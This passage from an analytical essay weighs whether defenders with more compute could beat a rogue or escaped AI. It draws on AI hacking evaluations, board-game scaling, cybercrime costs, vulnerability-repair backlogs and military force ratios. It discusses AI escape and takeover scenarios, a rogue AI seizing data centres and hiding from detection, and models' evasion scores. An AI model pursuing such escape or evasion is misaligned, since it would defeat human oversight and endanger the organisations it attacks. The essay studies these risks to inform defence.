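| 16 times | 18:1 | 4.5:1 | 2.3:1 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 25:1 | 3.2:1 | 1.2:1 | 6 months |

A reader of the LessWrong copy of MIRI's post objected that the high figures depend mostly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could therefore match those two with much less compute. The objection seems right about progress at the frontier, but the higher rates may still apply to a rogue AI trying to catch up with a leader that used compute inefficiently.

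Progress may also have sped up since those estimates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict text after the first stage of training. Their error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that other measures of capability didn't speed up to match.

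This error doesn't reliably indicate how capable a model is, because developers train the model further by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 12 points lower.

Kaplan says the 2026 Claude models needed so little compute because algorithms improved rapidly, according to Radar Digital. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to keep accelerating as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs, though McCandlish also said that compute still matters for AI research. Anthropic didn't publish which methods produced the gains or how large each gain was.

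A side with little compute may not get the full benefit of a new method even if it steals it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, one method saves 10 percent at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps as much at large scale as multiplying compute by 10 to 50. A rogue AI that had only enough compute for small training runs would therefore fall further behind than one would expect from its lag in months.

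### How far behind a rogue AI might be

A rogue AI built on an open model, one that anyone can download, would start behind the best closed models. Raschka measured the gap by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a capability index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

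At a sixfold yearly gain, those lags amount to factors of about 1.6 and 2.4. Against defenders with the best public model, a rogue AI with a 9 to 1 disadvantage in chips would face an effective disadvantage of 14 to 1 if it were based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 21 to 1 if it were based on Ergo.

The lag depends on when and how it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released it, and the gap then grew by a day each day. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks that models can complete, and concluded that either kind of model is good enough for tasks under eight hours. A lead of a few months might therefore matter little in a conflict made up of short tasks. As Raschka notes, companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so a defender inside such a company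 could be further ahead than these figures show.

An escaped copy of a company's newest model is as advanced as the company's own on the day it escapes. If the company hasn't released that model yet, the copy may even be ahead of the models available to every bank and hospital it attacks. But the copy consists of finished parameters and doesn't necessarily include the methods that produced them. Nesov guesses that new training methods from 2026 are worth about three times the compute, so that a rogue AI without them would need about three times as many chips as its developer to train an equally good successor.

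backslashN worried that if strong models need so little compute, governments can't rely on watching large data centres, because the unwatched chips elsewhere may soon be enough to train something dangerous. Nesov replied that this depends on where the danger begins. If Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the new methods cut that to a third, matching it would still take 10^26. That is about 8,000 H100s running for a year at 40 percent utilisation.

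The conversion from months to compute also may not hold for running models, because Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to train a model to a given level. A side that is three months ahead can reach the same level with about 1.6 times less training compute, but its finished model doesn't necessarily run 1.6 times as many workers per chip. In a conflict that ends within days, neither side has time to train anything, so each depends on the models it already has and the number of copies it can run.

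### What would settle the matter

Researchers could measure how work grows with compute by giving AI teams the same tasks while varying the number of copies and their speed separately. For example, teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies could each defend the same simulated network, first at 50 tokens a second and then at 500. If output rose almost in proportion to the number of copies, a share of compute would be a good measure of strength for that task. If output levelled off at 100 copies, a side with enough chips to run 1,000 copies might do no better than one with enough to run 100.

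Records from inside AI companies can't easily replace such a test, because the companies add workers and chips at the same time. METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the figure falls below 50 percent after allowing for the extra chips Anthropic would have bought for experiments.

Outsiders can't properly check either figure. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate their compute. Outsiders could use this data to see how many chips do each kind of work, but measuring how much an extra thousand copies add would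 require an experiment.

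## How far extra compute raises the odds of winning: board games and hacking tests

Even if one side gets nine times as much work out of its chips as the other, how often it wins depends on *m*, the exponent that sets how strongly a contest rewards greater effort. In board game experiments, *m* was between about 0.5 and 1.5 for programs that learn by playing. In tests of AI hacking, success also rose with compute, but only the attacker used any.

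### Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped grid. The first to connect their own two edges wins, and there are no draws. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex with a small version of AlphaZero, a program that learns only by playing against itself. The program uses the network to pick out promising moves, searches ahead from them, and then trains the network to prefer the moves that the search favoured.

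Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and varied the compute by changing the size of the networks and the length of their training. Copies saved at different stages of training gave 2,800 players, which played about 700 million games in all. Jones then gave each player an Elo rating, a system devised for chess in which only the gap between two ratings matters. A player whose rating is *D* points higher wins with probability

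1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

On every board, as training compute increased, the best achievable rating stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase, and flattened again at perfect play. Jones's rule of thumb for the rising part is that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games.

Elo ratings can be converted into *m*. If ratings rise by *c* points for each tenfold increase in compute, a player with compute *x* is rated *c* × log₁₀(*x*/*y*) points above one with compute *y*. The Elo formula then gives the first player's chance of winning as *x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*), where *m* = *c*/400. If *m* = 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the compute, so a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two thirds of games.

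The rule of thumb slightly understates Jones's own results. Neumann and Gros (*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, 2022) calculate from those results that *m* is about 1.3, so a player with twice its opponent's compute wins 71 percent of games. When Jones rated each player only by its games against one top player, the slope was 600 points, or an *m* of 1.5, though those ratings were noisier.

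Jones also describes a toy model that gives exactly *m* = 1. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. With two draws against one, each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two draws wins two thirds of the time. Hex might work similarly if more compute gives a player a larger pool of strategies and the player whose best strategy is stronger wins. Jones had no direct evidence for this and treated the match as a coincidence until other games showed the same thing.

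In the toy model's terms, copies of an AI that all think of the same plan have drawn only one number between them.

### Other games

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. In both games, *m* was 0.55, much lower than in Hex. They don't know why, but suggest the cause could be the games themselves or the networks, since Jones made networks deeper as well as wider. They also note that simulated football players improved with more training data at an exponent of roughly 0.5.

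| Contest | *m* | Chance of winning with twice the compute | With nine times | Lead needed to win 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 77% | 4,250 to 1 |
| Toy model with random numbers | 1 | 67% | 90% | 99 to 1 |
| Hex | 1.3 | 71% | 95% | 34 to 1 |

The figures in the last column are valid only if the trend continues over the whole range. They depend heavily on a number that varies widely between simple board games.

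These values of *m* are for training compute, but a short conflict would depend on the compute each side uses to run its models. On the 9×9 Hex board, Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search during play. Ten times as much search therefore adds about 425 points, which makes *m* about 1.1 for compute used during the game, up to the point where more search stops helping. Language models seem to need a larger increase in running compute to make up for less training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much compute to run the model, and finds that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens.

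A lead in compute stops helping once both players have enough to play perfectly. Suppose perfect play on some board takes 10 units of compute. Players with 90 and 10 units would both play perfectly, so they would split their games evenly if they took turns going first. The compute needed for perfect play in Hex rises sevenfold with each step up in board size, so in a more complicated game, a lead keeps helping until both players have more compute.

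*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between meeting a fixed standard and beating a rival. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so extra compute adds nothing if the goal is to beat a human, but it can still help against another chess program. Breaking into a network that never changes is like playing the human champion, while fighting defenders who are also improving is more like playing the other program.

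*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives language models Elo ratings in games where one model tries to get around oversight and another tries to stop it. As a model's general ability rises, its skill at a particular game is flat at first, then climbs, then levels off, much as in Hex. But the ratings compare models of different ability, not different amounts of compute, so they don't provide a value for *m*.

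### The 32-step network

The best-known tests of hacking with large compute budgets come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model gets network access and up to 100 million tokens per attempt, counting what it reads and what it writes.

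In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. That version also finished three of ten attempts on a second network that no model had completed before.

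*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps by July. The two best results were six and seven completed attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed one attempt.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded on it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

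The Last Ones has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but Zorz (2026) points out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that no person or AI responds to an attack. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, because it let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network.

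### More tokens or a better model

AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. The returns to extra tokens could still have been diminishing. AISI's charts use a logarithmic scale for tokens, so a straight line means that each doubling of tokens adds the same amount to the success rate, and each extra token adds less than the one before.

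AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found roughly that pattern on smaller hacking problems, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. Each doubling then adds about 5.4 percentage points, but the first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens and the last takes 25 million. To gain another 25 points at the same rate, the model would need 1.25 billion tokens in total.

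If we treat the network as an opponent whose effort never changes, this example also gives a very rough estimate of *m*. The odds of success rise about eightfold, from 1:19 to 3:7, while the number of tokens rises 25-fold. That corresponds to an *m* of about 0.65, between the values for Connect Four and Hex. This is only weak evidence, because the example is hypothetical and a real defender could respond by increasing its effort.

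Even steady gains per doubling eventually stop. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview, had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 probably lacked the skill to get further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

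Better models seem to have improved the results more than bigger budgets did. With the same 100 million tokens, the best average on The Last Ones rose from 16 steps for a model released in February to 28.5 for the leading models in July. On the smaller problems, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens let models solve only about 8 percent more of the tasks. The comparison is inexact because the tests differ, but Zero Energy also suggests that the model matters more, since GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and its successors always did.

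The two effects also depend on each other. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models make better use of large token budgets, mainly because they can solve harder problems and do so more reliably. Better models come partly from more training compute, so a side with more chips can have both better models and larger token budgets. But a token from a larger model usually takes more compute to produce, so equal token budgets don't mean equal compute.

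A side with an older model may therefore be unable to catch up by running it for longer. If a rogue AI is running something like GPT-5.6 Sol and the defenders have GPT-6.2 Astra, the defenders could have a large advantage even with an equal split of chips. The rogue AI could have that advantage if it is an escaped copy of the newest model and the defenders have an older one.

### Why neither setting is a war

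Hex players can see the whole board and must take turns. They can't use a win to gain more compute, or refuse to play and hide until conditions improve. In a real conflict, an attacker that took over a data centre could use the chips there in its next attack, which would make an early win more decisive than in Hex. An attacker that stayed hidden could limit how much of the majority's compute it had to face.

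The hacking tests barely measure hiding, because nobody is looking for the attacker. A model that gets better at breaking in doesn't necessarily get better at avoiding detection. When the security company Irregular tested the same two generations of OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent on evasion and GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets, despite its success on Zero Energy.

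Attempts on a simulated network also have no consequences. If a model succeeds in 30 percent of independent attempts, an attacker with enough compute for ten attempts has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But a real defender might notice the first failed attempt and close the opening. On the other hand, attackers can build on one another's work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model using the progress that a different model had made in breaking into a system.

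A war also consists of many contests, and how their results combine can matter as much as *m*. Suppose one side has twice the compute and wins each contest two thirds of the time, as it would at *m* = 1. If winning the war takes a majority of 11 independent contests, the side with more compute wins the war 88 percent of the time, the same as in a single contest with an *m* of about 2.8. If the weaker side needs to win only one of the 11, it wins the war 99 percent of the time.

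### Letting both sides spend

To measure *m* for hacking, researchers would need to vary the defender's compute as well as the attacker's. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses a setup close to the one needed, in which AI agents attack and defend the same simulated networks. The attacker starts from one machine and knows only the address of its entry point.

Suppose researchers used the same model on both sides and gave each side 10, 30, 90 or 270 million tokens, in all 16 combinations. With 100 runs of each combination, they could easily distinguish an *m* of 0.55 from an *m* of 1, because a side with nine times the budget would win 77 percent of the time if *m* were 0.55 and 90 percent if it were 1. Ten runs of each would be too few. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so all 1,600 runs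 would cost about $272,000.

The results might not fit a single *m*. Fogelson and colleagues note that attack and defence need not improve on the same scale, since one model might be better at finding flaws and another at fixing them. Suppose the attacker's strength grows in proportion to its compute, but the defender's grows only with the square root. If the two start out even and both get 100 times as much compute, the attacker becomes 100 times as strong and the defender only ten times, so the attacker wins 10 of every 11 contests. To stay even with an attacker whose compute grows ninefold, the defender would need 81 times as much compute as it started with.

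## What attack and defence cost in cybersecurity

Ordinary computer users have defended themselves against criminals for decades, and for some crimes they spend hundreds of times what the criminals earn. Much of that gap comes from who pays for security and what they spend the money on, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that defenders need many times the attacker's resources. Better evidence came in 2026, when AI companies began searching software for flaws on a huge scale.

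### What criminals earn and what everyone else pays

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separates what criminals earn from what victims lose and what everyone spends on defence. The researchers believed it was the first systematic study of the subject. One of its examples is a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1 billion on preventing spam. If a third of that spending was due to this botnet, defenders spent about $120 for every dollar its owners earned.

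MIT Technology Review's *No One Knows How Much Cybercrime Really Costs* (2016) describes a similar botnet, Grum, which earned nearly $3 million a year. It sent almost 20 percent of all spam, and spam cost the world an estimated $20 billion a year.

| Crime | Criminals' side | Other side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card fraud | $9.2 billion stolen | $2.4 billion on defences | 0.26 to 1 |
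| Online banking fraud | $690 million stolen | $1 billion on banks' technical defences | 1.4 to 1 |
| Spam from the 2010 botnet | $2.7 million earned | A third of $1 billion | 120 to 1 |
| Spam from Grum | $3 million earned | A fifth of $20 billion | 1,300 to 1 |
| Infecting one American PC | 13 cents paid | $100 or more to clean it | At least 770 to 1 |

The figures for fraud and infected PCs come from Anderson and colleagues, who warn that many of their worldwide estimates are rough. Only the last row shows what criminals spent. A criminal could pay a specialist $130 to infect 1,000 American PCs, and pay again after the owners had cleaned them.

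A follow-up study, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), found much the same pattern. New kinds of computer crime cost each citizen tens of cents a year, while defence cost tens of dollars, roughly 100 times as much. In a talk about both studies, Clayton (2020), one of the researchers, gave figures of 10 cents and about $100, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The 2012 study also put criminals' total earnings from these crimes at perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen, and the indirect and defence costs at ten times that or more. This research therefore supports ratios from 10 to 1 up to 1,000 to 1, depending on what one counts.

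Anderson and colleagues blame much of this on misplaced incentives. The owner of a hijacked computer has little reason to secure it if the spam goes to other people. Banks, merchants and service providers try to push losses onto one another, and police rarely pursue criminals in other countries. The world spent about $400 million a year on policing cybercrime, compared with $3.4 billion on antivirus software alone. The researchers recommended spending less on preparing for attacks and much more on catching attackers, since a small number of gangs cause many incidents.

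### Why a spending ratio isn't the ratio needed to win

Most of these figures compare defenders' costs with criminals' income, and we can't tell from a botnet's income what it cost to run. A spam filter also works against every spammer at once, so counting its whole cost against one spammer inflates the ratio. Defenders may also spend far more than they need to. Anderson and colleagues mention an extreme case from outside computing, the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost at most $500,000 to carry out. By 2008, the United States had spent over $3 trillion on defence and on the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. That is at least six million times the cost of the attacks, but the ratio doesn't show that so much spending was necessary.

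The ratios could also be too low for a conflict with a rogue AI. Online criminals try not to attract attention, and they give up on unprofitable crimes. An AI that wanted control of computers rather than money might keep up an attack even if it made no money.

What a defender should spend depends mainly on what it could lose. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb built the standard model of this choice. Suppose a firm expects to lose *E* dollars if it spends nothing on security, and spending *z* dollars reduces the expected loss to *E* × *e*^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. The firm's total cost is

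*E* × *e*^(−*kz*) + *z*

which is lowest when *z* = ln(*kE*)/*k*. As a fraction of the expected loss, the best amount to spend is therefore ln(*kE*)/(*kE*). That fraction is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent. If *kE* is 1 or less, security works so badly that the firm should spend nothing. If *kE* is 100, the firm should spend only about 5 percent, because a little security removes nearly all the risk.

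Gordon and Loeb found the same limit for a second family of curves, but it isn't a general law. For example, a firm should pay for a $900,000 repair if it would remove an entire $1 million expected loss. The model also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral and makes a single decision, and that attackers don't react to its defences. A rogue AI could try harder or choose another victim.

The model also gives a rough idea of how much organisations may underspend on security when they ignore harm to others. Suppose a hospital expects to lose $1 million from break-ins, and a rogue AI would use the hospital's servers to do $20 million of damage to others. If the hospital counts only its own loss, it should spend at most about $370,000 on security. If it counted everyone's losses, it might spend up to $7.7 million. A majority made up of organisations that count only their own losses could hold nearly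 all the world's compute and still protect much of it badly.

### Is security a matter of buying more tokens?

In April 2026, the technology writer Drew Breunig proposed a much simpler rule in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. He argued that if a model keeps finding ways in for as long as someone pays for tokens, defenders have to use more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will. He based this on AISI's finding that models attacking its 32-step network were still making progress at 100 million tokens. He estimated that each attempt with Claude Mythos Preview cost $12,500.

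Breunig compared this to proof of work, in which computers compete to add entries to Bitcoin's records by solving puzzles that can only be solved by trial and error. The more computing power someone has, the more often they win. In his account, attackers won't pay more for a successful attack than it is worth to them, so that value sets the price of security. If breaking into a program is worth $1 million to attackers, its defenders should be ready to spend slightly more than that.

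This ratio is close to 1 to 1 for each program, far below most of the ratios in the table. But slightly outspending the attacker may not be enough. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each scan has an independent 1 percent chance of finding any given flaw. The defender scans first and fixes every flaw it finds.

| Defender's scans | Attacker's scans | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 23 |
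| 200 | 100 | 8.5 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.004 |

The attacker ends up with 23 usable flaws if each side runs 100 scans, and almost certainly none if each runs 1,000. As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender becomes safe when it has enough compute to find nearly every flaw, even if the attacker has more.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who blogs as antirez, replied in *AI cybersecurity is not proof of work* that the comparison with proof-of-work puzzles is wrong, because enough work will always solve such a puzzle, whereas a model that scans the same code repeatedly eventually runs out of new paths to explore. After that, only a more capable model will find anything more.

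Sanfilippo's example is a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that comes from three details of its code. The program doesn't check where a range of data begins, a number can grow too large to be stored correctly, and one part of the code relies on a situation that should never arise. An attacker has to work out how the three combine. A weak model may report one of them because it resembles a familiar kind of bug, but Sanfilippo argues that no number of tokens will let it connect all three. He concludes that better models, and faster access to them, will matter more than the number of chips.

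In terms of the table, a weaker model might have a 1 percent chance per scan of finding each of 60 flaws and no chance of finding the other 40. A defender with that model could fix at most 60, so an attacker with a better model would have up to 40 left to use.

Most of the evidence from 2026 favours Sanfilippo. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in an academic test called CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Neither comparison holds spending constant, so longer searches may explain part of the improvement.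 In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objected that Anthropic had refused to release the details.

### Thousands of flaws found, hundreds repaired

In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. By May, Anthropic had concluded that the main limit on software security had become how fast people could check, report and repair flaws, rather than how fast they could find them. Breunig and Sanfilippo, by contrast, both treat finding flaws as the hard part.

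On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for open-source software as of November 2:

| Stage | Flaws | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
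| Repaired by maintainers | 629 | 1.7% |

Not every report went through every stage. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all reports.

By late May, maintainers had repaired 6 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, or 97 of 1,596, judging by the numbers that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. That share later rose to about 12 percent, but the backlog tripled over the same period, from about 1,500 to 4,500, because Anthropic reported roughly 650 flaws a month and maintainers repaired about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived.

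A much-quoted outside count includes only 217 repairs, 15 of them since September. It comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), by VulnCheck's own researcher Garrity, reports that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs in September. The real increase since then was therefore closer to 208 than to 15. Neither the 217 nor the 629 includes repairs that companies in the project made to their own software.

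Some of the reports didn't need a fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that of 34 reports from Anthropic, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. An attacker doesn't have the same problem with false alarms, since it can test whether an attack works.

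### When repair is slower than search

Extra compute for finding flaws helps little if repairs take months. Suppose an attacker needs 90 days to find a flaw. A defender with nine times the compute finds it in ten days, but writing the repair and getting users to install it takes another 90 days. The attacker then has ten days to use the flaw. With 99 times the compute, the defender would find the flaw in about a day, and the attacker would still have about a day to use it. If the defender instead kept its ninefold advantage and cut the time for writing and installing the repair to 45 days, the flaw would be fixed 35 days before the attacker found it.

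Writing a repair is only part of the delay, because users must also install it. Anthropic notes that its count of repaired flaws doesn't show whether users have done so. Repairs can also be expensive to develop and install. Anderson and colleagues report that developing one repair for critical software could cost up to $1 million, and that Google lost over $1 million in working time whenever it updated the core of the operating system on its employees' machines. Publishing a repair also gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was, so users who are slow to install it can be in more danger than before.

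AI could speed up repairs as well, but the results so far are mixed. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two 2026 models write repairs for six serious, complex flaws. Few repairs removed the flaw completely without side effects. The models often left some ways to exploit a flaw open, and sometimes changed how the program behaved. The six flaws were unusually hard, though, and newer models may do better.

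Organisations can move much faster when they control the code. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes this speed largely to their working on their own software. KIberblick, which runs a small flaw-finding service that checks each finding before reporting it, says that maintainers have repaired 80 percent of the 120 flaws it reported. Both figures come from the organisations selling the tools, but they suggest that the backlog exists mostly because too few people have the time and authority to make repairs. An aligned majority could ease that shortage with money and staff before a conflict starts.

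### One repair for many users

Defenders can spend far less in total when they share software. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, points out that when anyone spends tokens on securing an open-source library, all its users benefit. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same program, an attacker is willing to spend $50,000 on finding a flaw in it, and Breunig's rule holds. If each company had its own version, together they would have to spend over $500 million to be safe from that one attacker. With a shared version, they need to spend just over $50,000 in total, or about $5 each.

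Breunig adds that a flaw in a popular program is also worth more to attackers, so they will spend more to find one. Even if the attacker's budget rose a hundredfold, to $5 million, each company would need to pay only about $500. Getting them to pay at all is harder, since each would prefer to leave the cost to the others.

### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

Public records gained about 48,000 software flaws in 2025 and, by VulnCheck's count, 93,450 in 2026 up to November 9. This increase doesn't mean that software is getting worse, because flaws exist before anyone records them.

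Attackers seem to use very few of the flaws that AI finds. VulnCheck traced 442 recorded flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45 percent.

Defenders can't know in advance which few flaws attackers will choose, so they can't repair only those and ignore the rest. But they can make good guesses, for example by starting with flaws that anyone on the internet can reach. The low share of flaws that attackers exploit may also partly reflect how they work today. Criminals often have easier options, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password, and writing a working attack used to take skilled people a long time. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos make this much quicker and cheaper, so a rogue AI might exploit many flaws that human criminals would have left alone.

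### Do the flaws run out?

If a well-maintained program has a finite number of findable flaws, a defender that finds them all no longer needs more compute than the attacker. If there are always more to find, the defender has to keep searching for as long as anyone might attack, as Breunig says.

Researchers could test this by having two teams separately search a program that is no longer being changed. If one team finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 are the same, the program probably has about 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 flaws, of which the teams have found 80. If only three are the same, the total is probably about 1,000, and nearly 900 have yet to be found. Teams with similar models would tend to find the same easy flaws, making the estimate too low. The researchers should therefore repeat the search with each new generation of models. In Firefox, the better model found far more flaws than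 its predecessor, so even when one model can find no more, the next may still find many.

Different searchers may be starting to find the same flaws. Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicates in September and about 1,650 in November, more than a fifth of its entries. But Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump may reflect record-keeping. Some flaws also wait months to be reported, which gives other people time to find them too.

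Most programs also keep changing, and new code brings new flaws. Suppose developers add 20 flaws a month, and a monthly scan lets them repair half of the flaws present. The number remaining after each scan then settles at 20, however many the program had at first. If they repair 90 percent each month, it settles at about two. Developers could do better by scanning new code before they release it, because users would never be exposed to the flaws removed at that stage and would have no repair to install.

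## What force ratios decided in wars and insurgencies

Having more soldiers usually helps, but there is little historical evidence that any of the fixed ratios military planners often rely on is a threshold for winning. One rule says that an attacker needs three soldiers for every defender. Others say that a government fighting an insurgency needs ten soldiers for every insurgent, or twenty for every thousand inhabitants. If compute worked like soldiers, three to one would be a 75 percent share and ten to one would be 91 percent.

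### Where three to one comes from

Nobody knows who first stated the three-to-one rule. The Dupuy Institute knows of no original version that would make clear whether the ratio refers to soldiers, weapons or firepower. People sometimes suspect that the rule came from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, because *On War* calls superior numbers the most general principle of victory, but he didn't originate the ratio.

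The US Army later gave the rule a precise meaning. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019), a 2014 field manual claims that defenders have historically had a better than even chance of beating an attacker with about three times their strength. A similar claim appeared in a 1991 text for students at the army's staff college, but there the ratio was only a starting point for placing troops, since a commander could later reinforce or withdraw them.

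The 3:1 rule makes most sense for a single stretch of the front. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, limits it to equally competent opponents, where one side attacks head-on and the other defends prepared positions on good terrain. Under Lanchester's square law, if the fight is even when attackers outnumber defenders three to one, each defender is nine times as effective as each attacker.

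An attacker can have a three-to-one advantage where it concentrates its attack without having three times as many troops overall. Suppose a defender has ten divisions and puts one in each of ten sectors. An attacker with 15 divisions can send nine against three sectors and use the other six to keep the remaining defenders busy. Davis calculates that if the two sides break even at three to one in a sector, they break even at about 1.5 to 1 across the whole theatre, or between 1.2 and 2.1 to 1 under other assumptions about how each side concentrates its forces. In mobile warfare, where the defender has no prepared positions, an attacker might break even with slightly fewer troops than the defender.

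### Mearsheimer against Epstein

The best-known dispute about the three-to-one rule ran in the journal *International Security* in 1988 and 1989, when American strategists were debating whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The political scientist John Mearsheimer relied on it. Joshua Epstein objected to using a fixed ratio and proposed a model in which a defender gives up ground when its losses mount too quickly.

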